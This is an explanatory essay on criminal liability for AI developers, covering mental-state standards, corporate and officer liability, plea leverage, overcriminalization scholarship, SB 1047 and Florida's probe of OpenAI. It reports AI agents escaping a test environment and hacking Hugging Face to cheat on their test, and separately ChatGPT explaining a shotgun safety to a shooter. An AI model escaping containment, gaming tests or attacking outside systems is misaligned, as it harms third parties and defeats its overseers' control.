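# Overcriminalization and politicised prosecution in criminal enforcement of AI safety

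## What it means to enforce AI safety through criminal law

In criminal law, the state accuses a person or a company of a wrong against the public and asks a court to punish the offender. Governments already use it against firms that ship contaminated food, pay bribes or let workers die through carelessness. In 2026 a growing number of American lawmakers and scholars have proposed using it against companies whose AI systems cause serious harm, and sometimes against the people who run them. The proposals mainly target frontier developers, the few companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train the most capable AI models.

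Opponents answer that such crimes are hard to define, and that officials can use badly defined ones to target companies they dislike. To judge this objection, readers need to know something about how a prosecution works and how much discretion prosecutors have.

### Criminal and civil cases

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into a small firm's computers and destroys its records. The firm can bring a civil case against the developer to recover its losses. It can settle or drop the case, and it wins if the evidence makes its account more likely than not. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) points out that even this standard, called the preponderance of the evidence, can be hard to meet when a claim depends on what somebody intended. Governments can also bring civil cases and collect civil penalties, which work like fines but carry no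 conviction.

A state prosecutor brings a criminal case, and the victim can neither start it nor stop it. The prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, the most demanding standard in American law. A person who is convicted may go to prison. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, gives supporters' reason for also convicting companies, which can't be imprisoned: damages only move money between two parties, while a conviction condemns the conduct in public. A conviction can also support a court order to withdraw a model, or put the company on probation while it builds a compliance programme under supervision.

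### The ladder of mental states

Most crimes have two parts, a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind (mens rea). The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have borrowed from, defines four such states of mind, ranked by culpability. Strict liability ranks below all four.

One example can illustrate all five. A developer tests a new model before release and writes in the test report that the model may break into other organisations' computers. An executive approves the release anyway, and the model then breaks into a hospital's network.

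- Purpose: the executive wanted the break-in to happen, perhaps because the hospital was suing the company.
- Knowledge: the executive didn't want a break-in, but had read the report and was practically certain that one would follow.
- Recklessness: the executive understood that there was a substantial risk, had no good justification for taking it, and went ahead because a rival was about to launch.
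- Negligence: the executive never took in the danger, having skimmed the report or filed it unread, but a reasonable person in the job would have.
- Strict liability: the executive's state of mind is irrelevant. The company may have spent a month fixing the fault and had every reason to think it had succeeded, and the offence is complete all the same.

According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for practising lawyers, "knowingly" in most federal crimes means only that defendants were aware of the facts that made their conduct criminal, whether or not they knew it was illegal. Some regulatory crimes require that the defendant act "willfully", which also means knowing that the conduct was illegal. An executive who tells staff to stop passing on test reports can still be convicted, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance ("willful blindness") as knowledge.

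Few AI executives are likely to act with the most culpable state of mind. The hard cases involve recklessness, because a test result usually gives a probability of harm rather than a certainty. The older cases that Just Security collects had different outcomes. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto fuel-tank fire, alleging that executives knew of the design flaw and put cost savings first. The jury acquitted the company. When an Uber test car in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company or its engineers and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. In *People v. Knoller*, however, a California jury convicted a woman of second-degree murder after her dogs killed a neighbour, following roughly 30 earlier incidents and repeated warnings. The appeals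 centred on how much awareness of danger that crime requires. On this evidence, a general caution in a test report would probably not persuade a jury, though a log of thirty previous escapes might.

Slabe observes that the Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability, which requires no proof of fault, to regulatory and "public welfare" offences with modest penalties, and that it presumes a crime requires fault where the punishment and stigma are severe.

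### How guilt reaches companies and managers

A company has no mind of its own, so its guilt depends on the state of mind of the people who work for it. Under the American rule of respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), a company is guilty when an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and for the company's benefit. If the executive who approved a release was reckless, the law treats the developer as reckless too. The quality of the developer's safeguards doesn't affect its guilt, though a prosecutor may consider it when deciding whether to charge. English law is narrower and requires the offender to be a senior manager acting within the scope of their authority.

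Both rules require a guilty human, which makes them hard to apply to AI agents. If the model carries out the break-in and no employee had the required state of mind, there is no guilt to attribute to the company. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, whose proposal Slabe describes, would close this gap by treating an AI system that a firm controls and profits from much like an employee. Slabe prefers a new failure-to-prevent offence, which a company would commit when harm occurs and it cannot prove that it took reasonable precautions.

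Managers are ordinarily guilty only of crimes they took part in, helped with or agreed to. The exception is the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which rests on two Supreme Court cases about food and drugs.

In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the defendant was the president of a drug company that had shipped misbranded and adulterated medicines. He had no personal part in the shipments. The jury convicted him but could not agree about the company, and the Supreme Court let his conviction stand. *United States v. Park* (1975) concerned the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with some 36,000 employees, after inspectors found rodents in a warehouse. Park had left the problem to subordinates. The Court upheld his conviction too, holding that it was enough that he had the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so. Officers can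 defend themselves by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation.

Park was fined $250. Under an AI offence on the same pattern, a chief executive could be convicted of an unlawful release that a subordinate approved and the chief executive knew nothing about. Such a conviction would seem much fairer if the penalty were a $250 fine than if it were ten years in prison.

### Who decides what happens

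A prosecution begins with an investigation. Prosecutors and agencies such as the Federal Bureau of Investigation choose whom to look into, and they don't need proof of a crime to start. They can demand documents and testimony through a grand jury, a panel of citizens that meets in secret.

The prosecutor then chooses whom to charge and with what offence, or decides not to bring charges, as happened with Uber. A serious federal charge normally needs a grand jury's approval, but the grand jury hears mainly the prosecutor's side.

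A judge and jury control the outcome of a criminal case only if it goes to trial, and most defendants plead guilty instead, usually in return for fewer charges or a lighter sentence. The defendant can accept or refuse the prosecutor's offer. The plea needs a judge's approval, and the judge ordinarily sets the sentence. Companies can also avoid trial through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which the prosecutor files charges but suspends them while the company pays, reforms and cooperates. The two sides negotiate the terms, the judge has little say in them, and the prosecutor later decides whether the company has met them.

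Prosecutorial discretion is the power to decide whom to investigate, what to charge and what to settle. Every system needs it because no government can prosecute everything. It also creates prosecutorial leverage, the power to extract concessions by threatening charges, whether or not they would lead to a conviction. The outcome can depend on whether a defendant is willing to go to trial. The Justice Department accused both UPS and FedEx of carrying drugs for illegal online pharmacies. UPS settled for $40 million. FedEx was indicted in 2014, pleaded not guilty and went to trial. Four days into the trial, the department dropped the case without explaining why. The judge had already expressed doubt that prosecutors could prove what FedEx knew and intended. This does not prove that UPS would also have won at trial.

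### The law in December 2026

None of the three main American state statutes on frontier AI safety creates a crime. These are California's (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), New York's (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) and Illinois's (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), and they share most of their wording. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Catastrophic risk means the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit. Only California's statute is in force so far, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives its starting date.

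| State | Takes effect | Time to report an incident | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois | 1 January 2027 (framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028) | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only against developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A first violation therefore costs the smallest developers covered at most about 0.2 per cent of their annual revenue.

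The statutes mainly punish poor disclosure and broken promises, and releasing a dangerous model is not in itself a violation. In the hospital example, the developer would owe California a penalty if the release violated its own published framework, if it had made a materially false statement about the risk, or if it failed to report an incident that met the legal definition. Older criminal laws still apply to AI companies, and Florida prosecutors have begun to test how far, but those laws were not written with autonomous software in mind.

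A real example of that gap came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally, with some safeguards reduced, escaped their closed test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in an attempt to cheat on the test. The research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Its own technical report showed that the company had missed, and failed to act on, several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*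 (2026) recounts. Failing to notice a warning suggests negligence at most, but understanding a warning and setting it aside may be recklessness, a more serious level of fault.

Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. Slabe argues that no existing crime squarely fitted the conduct, and cites an analysis in which Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena found that the new state statutes arguably did not even require a report. California's definitions suggest why, since a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a cyberattack only if it reaches the catastrophic scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

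Criminal proposals have multiplied since, and Slabe's is one direct response to the breach. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The senators behind this push argue that liability would give companies more reason to stop attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further and would ban superintelligent AI, with prison terms of up to 20 years.

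### Two separate worries

Critics of these proposals often treat two complaints as one. The first is overcriminalization, which means making too much conduct criminal, or defining or punishing crimes too broadly, so that officials end up choosing whom to punish. The second is that officials will make that choice for political reasons. Either problem can occur without the other, as applying two different laws to the hospital example shows.

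Suppose first that a legislature makes it a crime to release any model after an internal test has flagged a danger, whatever the developer did about it. Tests are meant to find dangers, so careful developers would commit this crime with nearly every release, while a developer that never tested its models would not commit it at all. If a scrupulous prosecutor with no interest in politics charges every company whose case reaches the office, no official has abused the law, but it is still far too broad.

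Suppose instead that the legislature passes a much narrower law that bans knowingly lying to the state about a test result. Two developers tell the same lie, and the attorney general charges only the one whose chief executive gave money to the opposing political party. The law is clear and sensible and the defendant is guilty, so the only abuse is in the choice of whom to charge.

The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *On the Money*, wants AI executives to face prosecution under existing laws, yet predicts that after a major incident the Trump Justice Department would most likely threaten charges to extract a payment. This is a forecast, not evidence, but it could come true without any new crime being created. Governments can also apply political pressure without using criminal law. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model,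 which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, objects that the company got no due process, though whether the order was justified is in dispute.

Overcriminalization can make politicised prosecution harder to detect. Under an overbroad law, nearly every developer is guilty of something, so a politically motivated prosecutor could always point to a real violation, and an outsider would struggle to tell that prosecutor from an honest one.

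## The general case against overcriminalization

The worry that broad laws give prosecutors power is much older than AI. *Prosecutorial Decriminalization* (Luna, 2012) traces the word "overcriminalization" to a 1962 article by the law professor Sanford Kadish. Legal scholars have since developed the argument mostly for drug laws, fraud laws and business regulation. Their reasoning also applies to AI proposals because it concerns the incentives that legislators, prosecutors and defendants have when a criminal law is broad, whatever its subject.

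### What counts as too much criminal law

In *Six Questions About Overcriminalization*, Husak (2022) describes the complaint about overcriminalization as being that the state too often uses criminal law on social problems it could better handle by other means. Few scholars object to criminal laws merely because there are many of them. People who disagree about the alternatives to criminal law will also disagree about whether a particular crime is an example of overcriminalization.

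In *The Overcriminalization Phenomenon*, Luna (2005) identifies six kinds of overcriminalization and regards them all as punishment without justification. The AI counterparts in the last column are invented.

| Kind | Luna's example | An AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Untenable offences | Catching lobsters in Maine with anything but a conventional trap | Releasing a chatbot that gets a fact wrong |
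| Superfluous statutes | Carjacking, which robbery laws already covered | A separate crime of hacking with AI, where hacking is already a crime |
| Doctrines that overextend guilt | Six months in prison for a construction supervisor whose employee ruptured an oil pipeline with a backhoe | Convicting a chief executive of a release that a subordinate approved |
| Crimes beyond the legislature's authority | Federal crimes for breaking boxing safety rules | A state crime aimed at models trained and sold entirely elsewhere |
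| Grossly disproportionate punishment | Fifteen years for possessing a single bullet and no gun | Ten years for filing an incident report a day late |
| Excessive or pretextual enforcement | Police using minor traffic violations as an excuse to search for drugs | Investigators using a late report as an excuse to search a company's internal messages |

Some of Luna's examples seem less clear-cut on closer inspection. The pipeline offence required negligence, so the jury had to find that the supervisor had been careless. Luna also counts certain antitrust crimes as untenable because the conduct resembles ordinary aggressive business. Supporters of tough antitrust enforcement will disagree, and settling that argument requires a theory of what the state may punish, not just a classification of offences.

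Douglas Husak, a philosopher at Rutgers University, proposed one in the book *Overcriminalization* (2008). Husak would allow a new crime only if it meets seven conditions:

1. The law must aim to prevent a nontrivial harm or evil.
2. The conduct must be wrongful in some sense.
3. Offenders must deserve the punishment they get.
4. People who want the new crime must make the case for it.
5. The state must have a substantial interest in the law's purpose.
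6. The law must directly advance that purpose.
7. The law must reach no further than it has to.

Husak thinks criminal law already accepts conditions 1 to 4, since it could hardly justify punishing anyone without them. Conditions 5 to 7 come from a test in American constitutional law called intermediate scrutiny. Courts usually apply a much weaker test to criminal statutes, requiring only some rational basis. *Is There Too Much Criminal Law?*, by Green, describes Husak's theory as a "minimalist" conception of criminal law.

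The law against releasing any model after an internal test has flagged a danger aims at a real harm, which the state has a substantial interest in preventing. But it also punishes a developer who found and fixed the fault, and who has done nothing wrong. It may also backfire by discouraging tests, and a narrower law against reckless releases would cover most of the cases that matter. The broader law therefore fails conditions 2, 3, 6 and 7. A law against recklessly releasing a model that then kills people would probably pass all seven. Husak's theory supports writing AI crimes narrowly, but it gives no general reason to avoid them.

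The conditions may also be weaker than they look. In *Overcriminalization*, a review of the book of the same name, the legal philosopher John Gardner points out that every legislature believes it is targeting some harm, so condition 1 rules out almost nothing. The usual problem is that the law fails to reduce the harm, or makes it worse by driving the activity underground. Gardner finds condition 2 circular because breaking a justified law is wrong, so a legislator has to know whether the law is justified before applying the condition. He would ask instead whether the law prevents enough harm to be worth the punishment.

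*Overcriminalization as vulnerable citizenship* argues that new British terrorism and money-laundering offences are compatible with Husak's conditions if they are read as protecting potential victims. His theory may therefore justify the laws he set out to limit. AI safety offences could be defended in the same way, which makes the theory harder to use against them. If a legislator sincerely fears that a model could kill thousands of people, the state's interest is clearly substantial, and quite broad laws can seem necessary.

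### Why legislatures keep adding crimes

Many scholars think there is too much criminal law, yet legislatures keep making more. Stuntz (2001) gives the best-known explanation in *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law*, arguing that broadly defined crimes suit both the legislators who write them and the officials who enforce them.

Legislators gain from passing new criminal laws because voters like to see them act against wrongdoing and such laws are easy to pass. If a law is too broad, legislators can count on prosecutors not to charge sympathetic people under it, and the public will mostly blame the prosecutor if one does. Prosecutors gain because a broad crime is easier to prove, and a second crime covering the same conduct gives them another charge to bargain with. Neither group has much reason to ask for narrower wording. Stuntz concludes that prosecutors are the system's "real lawmakers",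 and that a criminal code gives a misleading picture of who goes to prison.

Luna's cases illustrate this. A federal jury convicted a union leader of a separate crime, making a false statement, for answering "no" when investigators asked about taking a bribe. An AI executive who falsely told federal investigators "I never saw that test report" would run the same risk today, without any new AI law. Fraud law expanded similarly. Congress defined fraud to include depriving someone of "honest services", so prosecutors no longer had to show that the victim lost money or property, and they convicted a university professor for granting degrees to students who had plagiarized. The Supreme Court limited the honest-services law to bribes and kickbacks in 2010, so courts do sometimes reverse this kind of expansion, though here it took them more than twenty years.

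Legislatures can narrow criminal law as well as expand it, so the standard view of overcriminalization is too strong as a general rule. *Rethinking Overcriminalization* sums up that view as a "one-way ratchet". Few people lobby against new crimes and legislators fear voting to repeal old ones, so criminal law expands and never contracts. Yet drug laws, long the critics' favourite example, have been relaxed. Husak notes that by 2022 more than half of Americans lived in places that allowed medical marijuana and that 19 states allowed recreational use. Oregon went further and decriminalised small amounts of all drugs, then reversed itself in 2024.

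Stuntz's account may also fit AI companies less well than it fits drug dealers. It works best where the people at risk of prosecution have no political influence, and OpenAI has lobbyists. The three state laws on frontier AI carry only civil penalties, though his account would lead us to expect criminal ones.

A disaster could change that. Luna recalls how California passed its "three strikes" law, which imposes sentences of 25 years to life on some repeat offenders. The bill had stalled until a man with a long criminal record murdered a twelve-year-old girl. Legislators then felt they had to pass it. One state senator said, "I'm going to vote for these turkeys because constituents want me to." Several of the current criminal proposals on AI followed the breach of Hugging Face, in which nobody died. After an incident with casualties, a legislature would probably draft much faster and more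 broadly.

### How prosecutors turn charges into guilty pleas

Broad and overlapping crimes matter most before trial. Suppose prosecutors are investigating the executive in the hospital example, and the legislature has made it a crime to recklessly release a dangerous model and a separate crime to recklessly endanger a critical computer system. Both crimes cover the executive's decision to release the model. American law generally lets prosecutors charge both, as long as each requires proof of a fact that the other does not.

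Charging both offences, known as stacking, raises the sentence the executive could receive, perhaps to a level the prosecutor would consider excessive if a judge imposed it. The prosecutor then offers to drop one charge and recommend a short sentence in return for a guilty plea. As Husak explains, the offer works only if the sentence after a trial would be clearly longer than the sentence after a plea. Defendants who insist on a trial and lose therefore tend to get more punishment than their conduct deserves.

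An invented example shows how large the effect can be. The executive faces one charge, with a 30 per cent chance of conviction at trial and a five-year sentence if convicted. The average outcome of going to trial is

0.30 × 5 years = 1.5 years.

A risk-neutral defendant, meaning one who cares only about the average outcome, would accept any plea offer of less than 1.5 years. The prosecutor would probably lose this case in court but can still obtain a conviction and a year in prison through a plea.

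The second charge also carries a 30 per cent chance of conviction and a five-year sentence. Its effect depends on whether the two verdicts are correlated and whether the judge orders the sentences to run concurrently (at the same time) or consecutively (one after the other).

| Charges | Verdicts | Sentences | Chance of any conviction | Longest rational plea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | | | 30% | 1.5 years |
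| Two | Both or neither | Concurrent | 30% | 1.5 years |
| Two | Independent | Concurrent | 51% | 2.55 years |
| Two | Both or neither | Consecutive | 30% | 3 years |
| Two | Independent | Consecutive | 51% | 3 years |

The 51 per cent is the chance that the executive is convicted on at least one charge, or 1 − (0.70 × 0.70). With concurrent sentences, the average sentence is 0.51 × 5 = 2.55 years. With consecutive sentences, each charge adds 1.5 years to the average, whether or not the verdicts are correlated.

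So the second charge can double the sentence a rational defendant would accept in a plea deal, or leave it unchanged, even though the executive did the same thing in every row. Real cases usually fall in between. Overlapping charges rest on much the same evidence, so the verdicts tend to match, and federal judges often impose concurrent sentences for closely related crimes. Critics overstate a real problem when they assume that every extra charge adds its full maximum sentence.

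An executive with a 30 per cent chance of conviction faces the same choice whether innocent or guilty, and most people fear a long sentence enough to accept a plea deal that is harsher than the average outcome at trial. Executives, however, can usually afford good lawyers and a long trial. A guilty plea may also end their careers, which the calculation leaves out, so a short sentence is a worse deal for them than it appears. I therefore expect stacking charges to be less effective against the head of an AI company than against a drug defendant in jail awaiting trial.

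### What an indictment does to a company

An indictment can badly damage a company before any verdict. The standard example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 amid an accounting fraud. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents as a federal investigation approached. The Justice Department indicted the firm in March 2002, and many clients left before the trial began. In June, a jury convicted Andersen of corruptly persuading employees to destroy evidence. By the end of August, the firm, which had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, had stopped auditing public companies, the core of its business.

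In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction because the trial judge's instructions had let jurors convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. The Justice Department did not retry the case, but by then little of the firm remained.

Andersen shows how little an appeal can repair, but it is a poor guide to how often indicted companies collapse. The Court found a legal error but did not declare the firm innocent. The Enron scandal was driving clients away regardless of the charge, and an auditor's business depends on trust, so a criminal charge hurts it more than it would hurt most businesses. FedEx kept operating through two years under indictment. Scholars of corporate crime also dispute that Andersen's fate was typical. A frontier developer might fall between Andersen and FedEx, since banks, hospitals and government agencies could drop an indicted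 supplier while ordinary subscribers stayed.

Another invented example shows why this matters for prosecutorial leverage. Suppose an indictment would cost a developer $400 million in lost customers whatever the verdict, and a conviction would add a $100 million fine. With a 30 per cent chance of conviction, fighting the case costs an average of

$400 million + (0.30 × $100 million) = $430 million.

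If settling before the indictment would keep its customers, the developer should be willing to pay up to $430 million. Only $30 million of that depends on the strength of the evidence, so the developer would still pay up to $400 million to avoid a charge that had no chance of ending in conviction. A new AI crime would therefore be useful to an official who wants concessions mainly because it would make the threat of a charge easier to believe.

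### Number, vagueness and intent

Critics of overcriminalization often move between three claims: that there are too many crimes, that they are defined too vaguely, and that they require too little intent. The evidence and the remedy differ for each claim.

The number of federal crimes is hard to establish, partly because lawyers don't agree on what counts as a crime and a single section of a statute can contain several offences. Nobody doubts that the number has grown enormously. Husak reports Stuntz's figure of 183 federal offences in 1873, a Justice Department estimate of about 3,000 in the 1980s, and later studies that found more than 4,500. Guesses at the number of regulations that carry criminal penalties range from 10,000 to 300,000.

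But the number of crimes is a poor measure of how much power prosecutors have. Gardner notes that a legislature could cut the number without legalising anything, by making each crime broader. Ten narrow laws against specific lies to regulators would threaten only people who tell those lies, so they could give prosecutors less power than one law against "operating AI irresponsibly", which could threaten the whole industry.

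In *Three Felonies a Day* (2009), the best-known complaint about vagueness, the civil-liberties lawyer Harvey Silverglate argues that federal laws such as those on fraud and obstruction are so vague that a busy professional may commit several crimes a day without realising it. He concludes that prosecutors can find a charge against almost anyone they choose. The Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Policymakers* (2017) similarly remarks that it seems as if most Americans are now criminals.

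The "three" in Silverglate's *Three Felonies a Day* is a figure of speech, and the book does not measure how many crimes people commit. It argues from prosecutions that Silverglate considers abusive. These cases can show that prosecutors sometimes stretch vague laws, but not how often, because he picked them for being troubling. Courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague, so the worst-drafted laws may not survive a challenge.

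*Without Intent* (2010), a joint study by the conservative Heritage Foundation and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, provides some numerical evidence for the claim about intent. It examined 446 non-violent, non-drug offences proposed in Congress in 2005 and 2006, and judged that 57 per cent of them, or about 254, lacked an adequate requirement of a guilty mind. Congress enacted 23 of these.

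The number of offences enacted, 23, is more informative than the widely quoted 57 per cent, because only about one in eleven of the badly drafted proposals became law. The standard of adequacy was also demanding, since it was meant to protect people who neither intended to break the law nor had reason to know that their conduct was wrongful enough to be criminal. Many ordinary offences that require a defendant to act "knowingly" fall short of it. Courts also often read a fault requirement into a statute that doesn't mention one, so a bill can look harsher than it would be in practice. Still, the study found that Congress was creating nearly one crime a month with a weak intent requirement, and two organisations that seldom agree both thought this was wrong. The issue has since become partisan. President Trump told agencies in 2021 to avoid strict liability crimes, President Biden rescinded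 the order, and Trump issued another in 2025.

Fixing one of these defects may leave the others in place. A law against "knowingly operating an unsafe AI system" requires a guilty mind but is still vague, because nobody can be sure what "unsafe" covers. A law that punishes any incident report filed after 72 hours is clear, but it would convict a compliance officer who missed the deadline because they were in hospital. Adding "knowingly" is a common reform proposal, and it would help the compliance officer much more than the operator, because the law against unsafe operation already contains the word.

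### Do unused laws matter?

The strangest criminal laws cited in this literature do very little harm. Federal law forbids unauthorised use of the image of Woodsy Owl, a cartoon mascot for protecting the environment, and Husak observes that officials almost never enforce laws of this kind. Such laws can hardly account for much unjust punishment. Husak thinks the way criminal law is applied in practice is a better measure of overcriminalization than what the statutes say.

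The Heritage Foundation's *The Extent of America’s Overcriminalization Problem* replies that society should correct unjust cases even if there are only a few, and should not rely on clemency to do it. That is a fair answer about the victims of such cases, but it doesn't show that obscure laws give prosecutors much extra power, and they may not. Husak cites the legal scholar Rachel Harmon, who doubts that repealing minor offences would restrain the police, because officers could still find a charge under other laws. Repealing obscure laws probably wouldn't restrain federal prosecutors in cases against companies either, because they already have broad laws on fraud, conspiracy and false statements and use them constantly.

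If prosecutors can already threaten an AI company under existing law, one more narrow offence may not add much to their power, which weakens the case against new AI crimes in one respect. A broad offence aimed directly at releasing models would add more, since it would cover something every developer has to do.

Prosecutors also use their discretion to spare people, sometimes for openly political reasons. Husak describes local prosecutors who refused to enforce laws that Republican legislatures had passed, including a Georgia ban on giving food or water to people waiting to vote. People who admire those decisions can't easily object to prosecutorial discretion itself. Many critics of overcriminalization also call for more prosecutions of corporations. Husak takes this as a sign that few people really think the size of the criminal law is its most urgent problem.

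Husak's most serious challenge to the critics concerns fraud, one of the broadest and most heavily used federal crimes. Drawing on work by the legal scholar Samuel Buell, Husak argues that courts and prosecutors apply fraud law much more narrowly than its wording allows. They look for people who knew they were breaking the norms of their own market, so someone who honestly believed a sales tactic was acceptable is generally safe. If that is right, a very broad statute can operate quite fairly for decades.

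Buell describes legal practice rather than surveying cases, so his account doesn't show how many defendants that practice fails to protect. It also depends on settled norms and on prosecutors who want to apply the law fairly, and AI safety may lack both. Used-car dealers know roughly which lies their trade tolerates, but frontier developers still disagree about how much testing a model needs before release. An executive can hardly know that a decision breaks the industry's norms if the industry hasn't agreed on any. A broad statute also offers little protection against a prosecutor who doesn't want to apply the law fairly.

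## Libertarian and civil-liberties objections to criminal AI laws

Critics of criminal AI laws have had proposals to argue about since at least 2024, when a California AI safety bill included one criminal clause.

### The perjury clause in SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, test the models and take precautions against "critical harms" such as mass casualties. The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024). The version in LegiScan's *Bill Text* also required developers to certify their compliance to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury, which would have made lying in the certification a crime.

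Developers had to include predictions as well as facts in the certificate. They had to describe the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms a model might reasonably cause, and assess the risk that their safety protocol would fail to prevent those harms. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, quoted these requirements in a letter to Wiener.

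Y Combinator, which invests in startups, claimed that developers could go to jail for simply failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Brookings found critics who went further and spoke of jail for the "thoughtcrime" of doing AI research. Wiener replied in a public letter on 1 July that the jail claim was false, because perjury requires a deliberate lie.

Wiener was right about Y Combinator's version of the perjury objection, since someone who fails to foresee a misuse has made a mistake rather than lied. Andreessen Horowitz largely conceded this in August and made a better argument. Perjury in California requires "willfulness", which the firm defined as a willingness to commit the act and knowledge of the facts in question. But the certificate required judgments about risk, and it is hard to say what "the facts" are in a judgment.

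Suppose the executive in the hospital example had signed such a certificate, stating that the model had escaped its test environment four times and that the remaining risk was low. The first statement is a factual claim, but the second is an opinion on which honest engineers could disagree. After the hospital's network goes down, a prosecutor could argue that the executive never believed the risk was low. The firm predicted that officers would protect themselves by listing every conceivable disaster, which would make the certificates much less useful to the state.

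California's perjury statute helps the critics here, because it treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker doesn't know to be true as equivalent to a deliberate falsehood. An executive who wrote "this model cannot help anyone build a weapon" would have taken a real risk. The executive could have avoided most of that risk by writing "our tests found no sign that it can, but they covered only two kinds of weapon", which a regulator would prefer anyway.

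The objection was stronger against an earlier draft, which required developers to certify, before training a model, whether it would have hazardous capabilities. Developers can't test a model before it exists, and Chris Lengerich, a startup founder quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, called the requirement impossible.

Wiener removed the clause in mid-August. Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the amended bill created no new criminal liability. Developers would instead send the attorney general "statements of compliance". Existing law on giving false documents to a public agency would apply to these statements, so a developer who lied outright could still have been liable.

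OpenAI came out against the bill within days of the concession, while Anthropic, which had asked for changes, decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to LegiPlex, mainly because it covered models based on their size and cost rather than the risk of their uses. The threat of prison drew headlines but was a small part of the disagreement. Six of the seven complaints in Andreessen Horowitz's letter would also have applied to a purely civil law.

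California's next attempt, SB 53, became the disclosure law now in force. It bans false statements about catastrophic risk under a civil penalty, and a California State Assembly committee analysis notes an exemption for statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption doesn't cover an executive who honestly made an unreasonable forecast, though perjury law generally wouldn't have punished that executive. In that respect the civil rule is stricter than the criminal clause it replaced, although the penalty is a fine rather than prison.

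### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, proposed the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which Congress never took up. It would have created a federal agency to license the most dangerous AI systems, given the agency emergency powers, and backed parts of the scheme with criminal penalties. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, called it the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read in his career.

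Chilson objected to the whole system of permits and emergency powers, so deleting the crimes would not have answered him. But licensing also makes it harder to solve overcriminalization through clear drafting. "Training a model without a permit" is about as clear as a crime can be, because a developer either has the permit or doesn't. The discretion moves to the agency that grants permits. An administrator who disliked a company could refuse it a permit, and the company would then be committing a crime whenever it did its ordinary work.

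### Florida investigates OpenAI

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, then 20, with murder and intend to seek the death penalty.

Caputo (2026), in *Uthmeier investigating whether ChatGPT is criminally liable for FSU shooting*, describes more than 13,000 messages in Ikner's ChatGPT history, many about his appearance and feelings of worthlessness. On the morning of the shooting, he asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university, how many victims it took to attract national coverage, and when the student union was busiest. Three minutes before the attack, he asked how to take the safety off a shotgun, and ChatGPT told him.

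On 21 April 2026, Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in the announcement (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). His theory was that OpenAI might be an accomplice. Florida law treats anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as just as responsible as the person who commits it.

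Prosecutors prepared two subpoenas. One was for Ikner's account information. The other was for more than two years of OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others and on reporting crimes to the police, as well as organisation charts for three dates and a list of every employee working on ChatGPT. Uthmeier said he wanted to determine "what people knew".

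OpenAI denied responsibility. Its spokeswoman said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources across the internet and had not encouraged illegal activity. She also said that the company had shared information with the police on its own initiative (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*).

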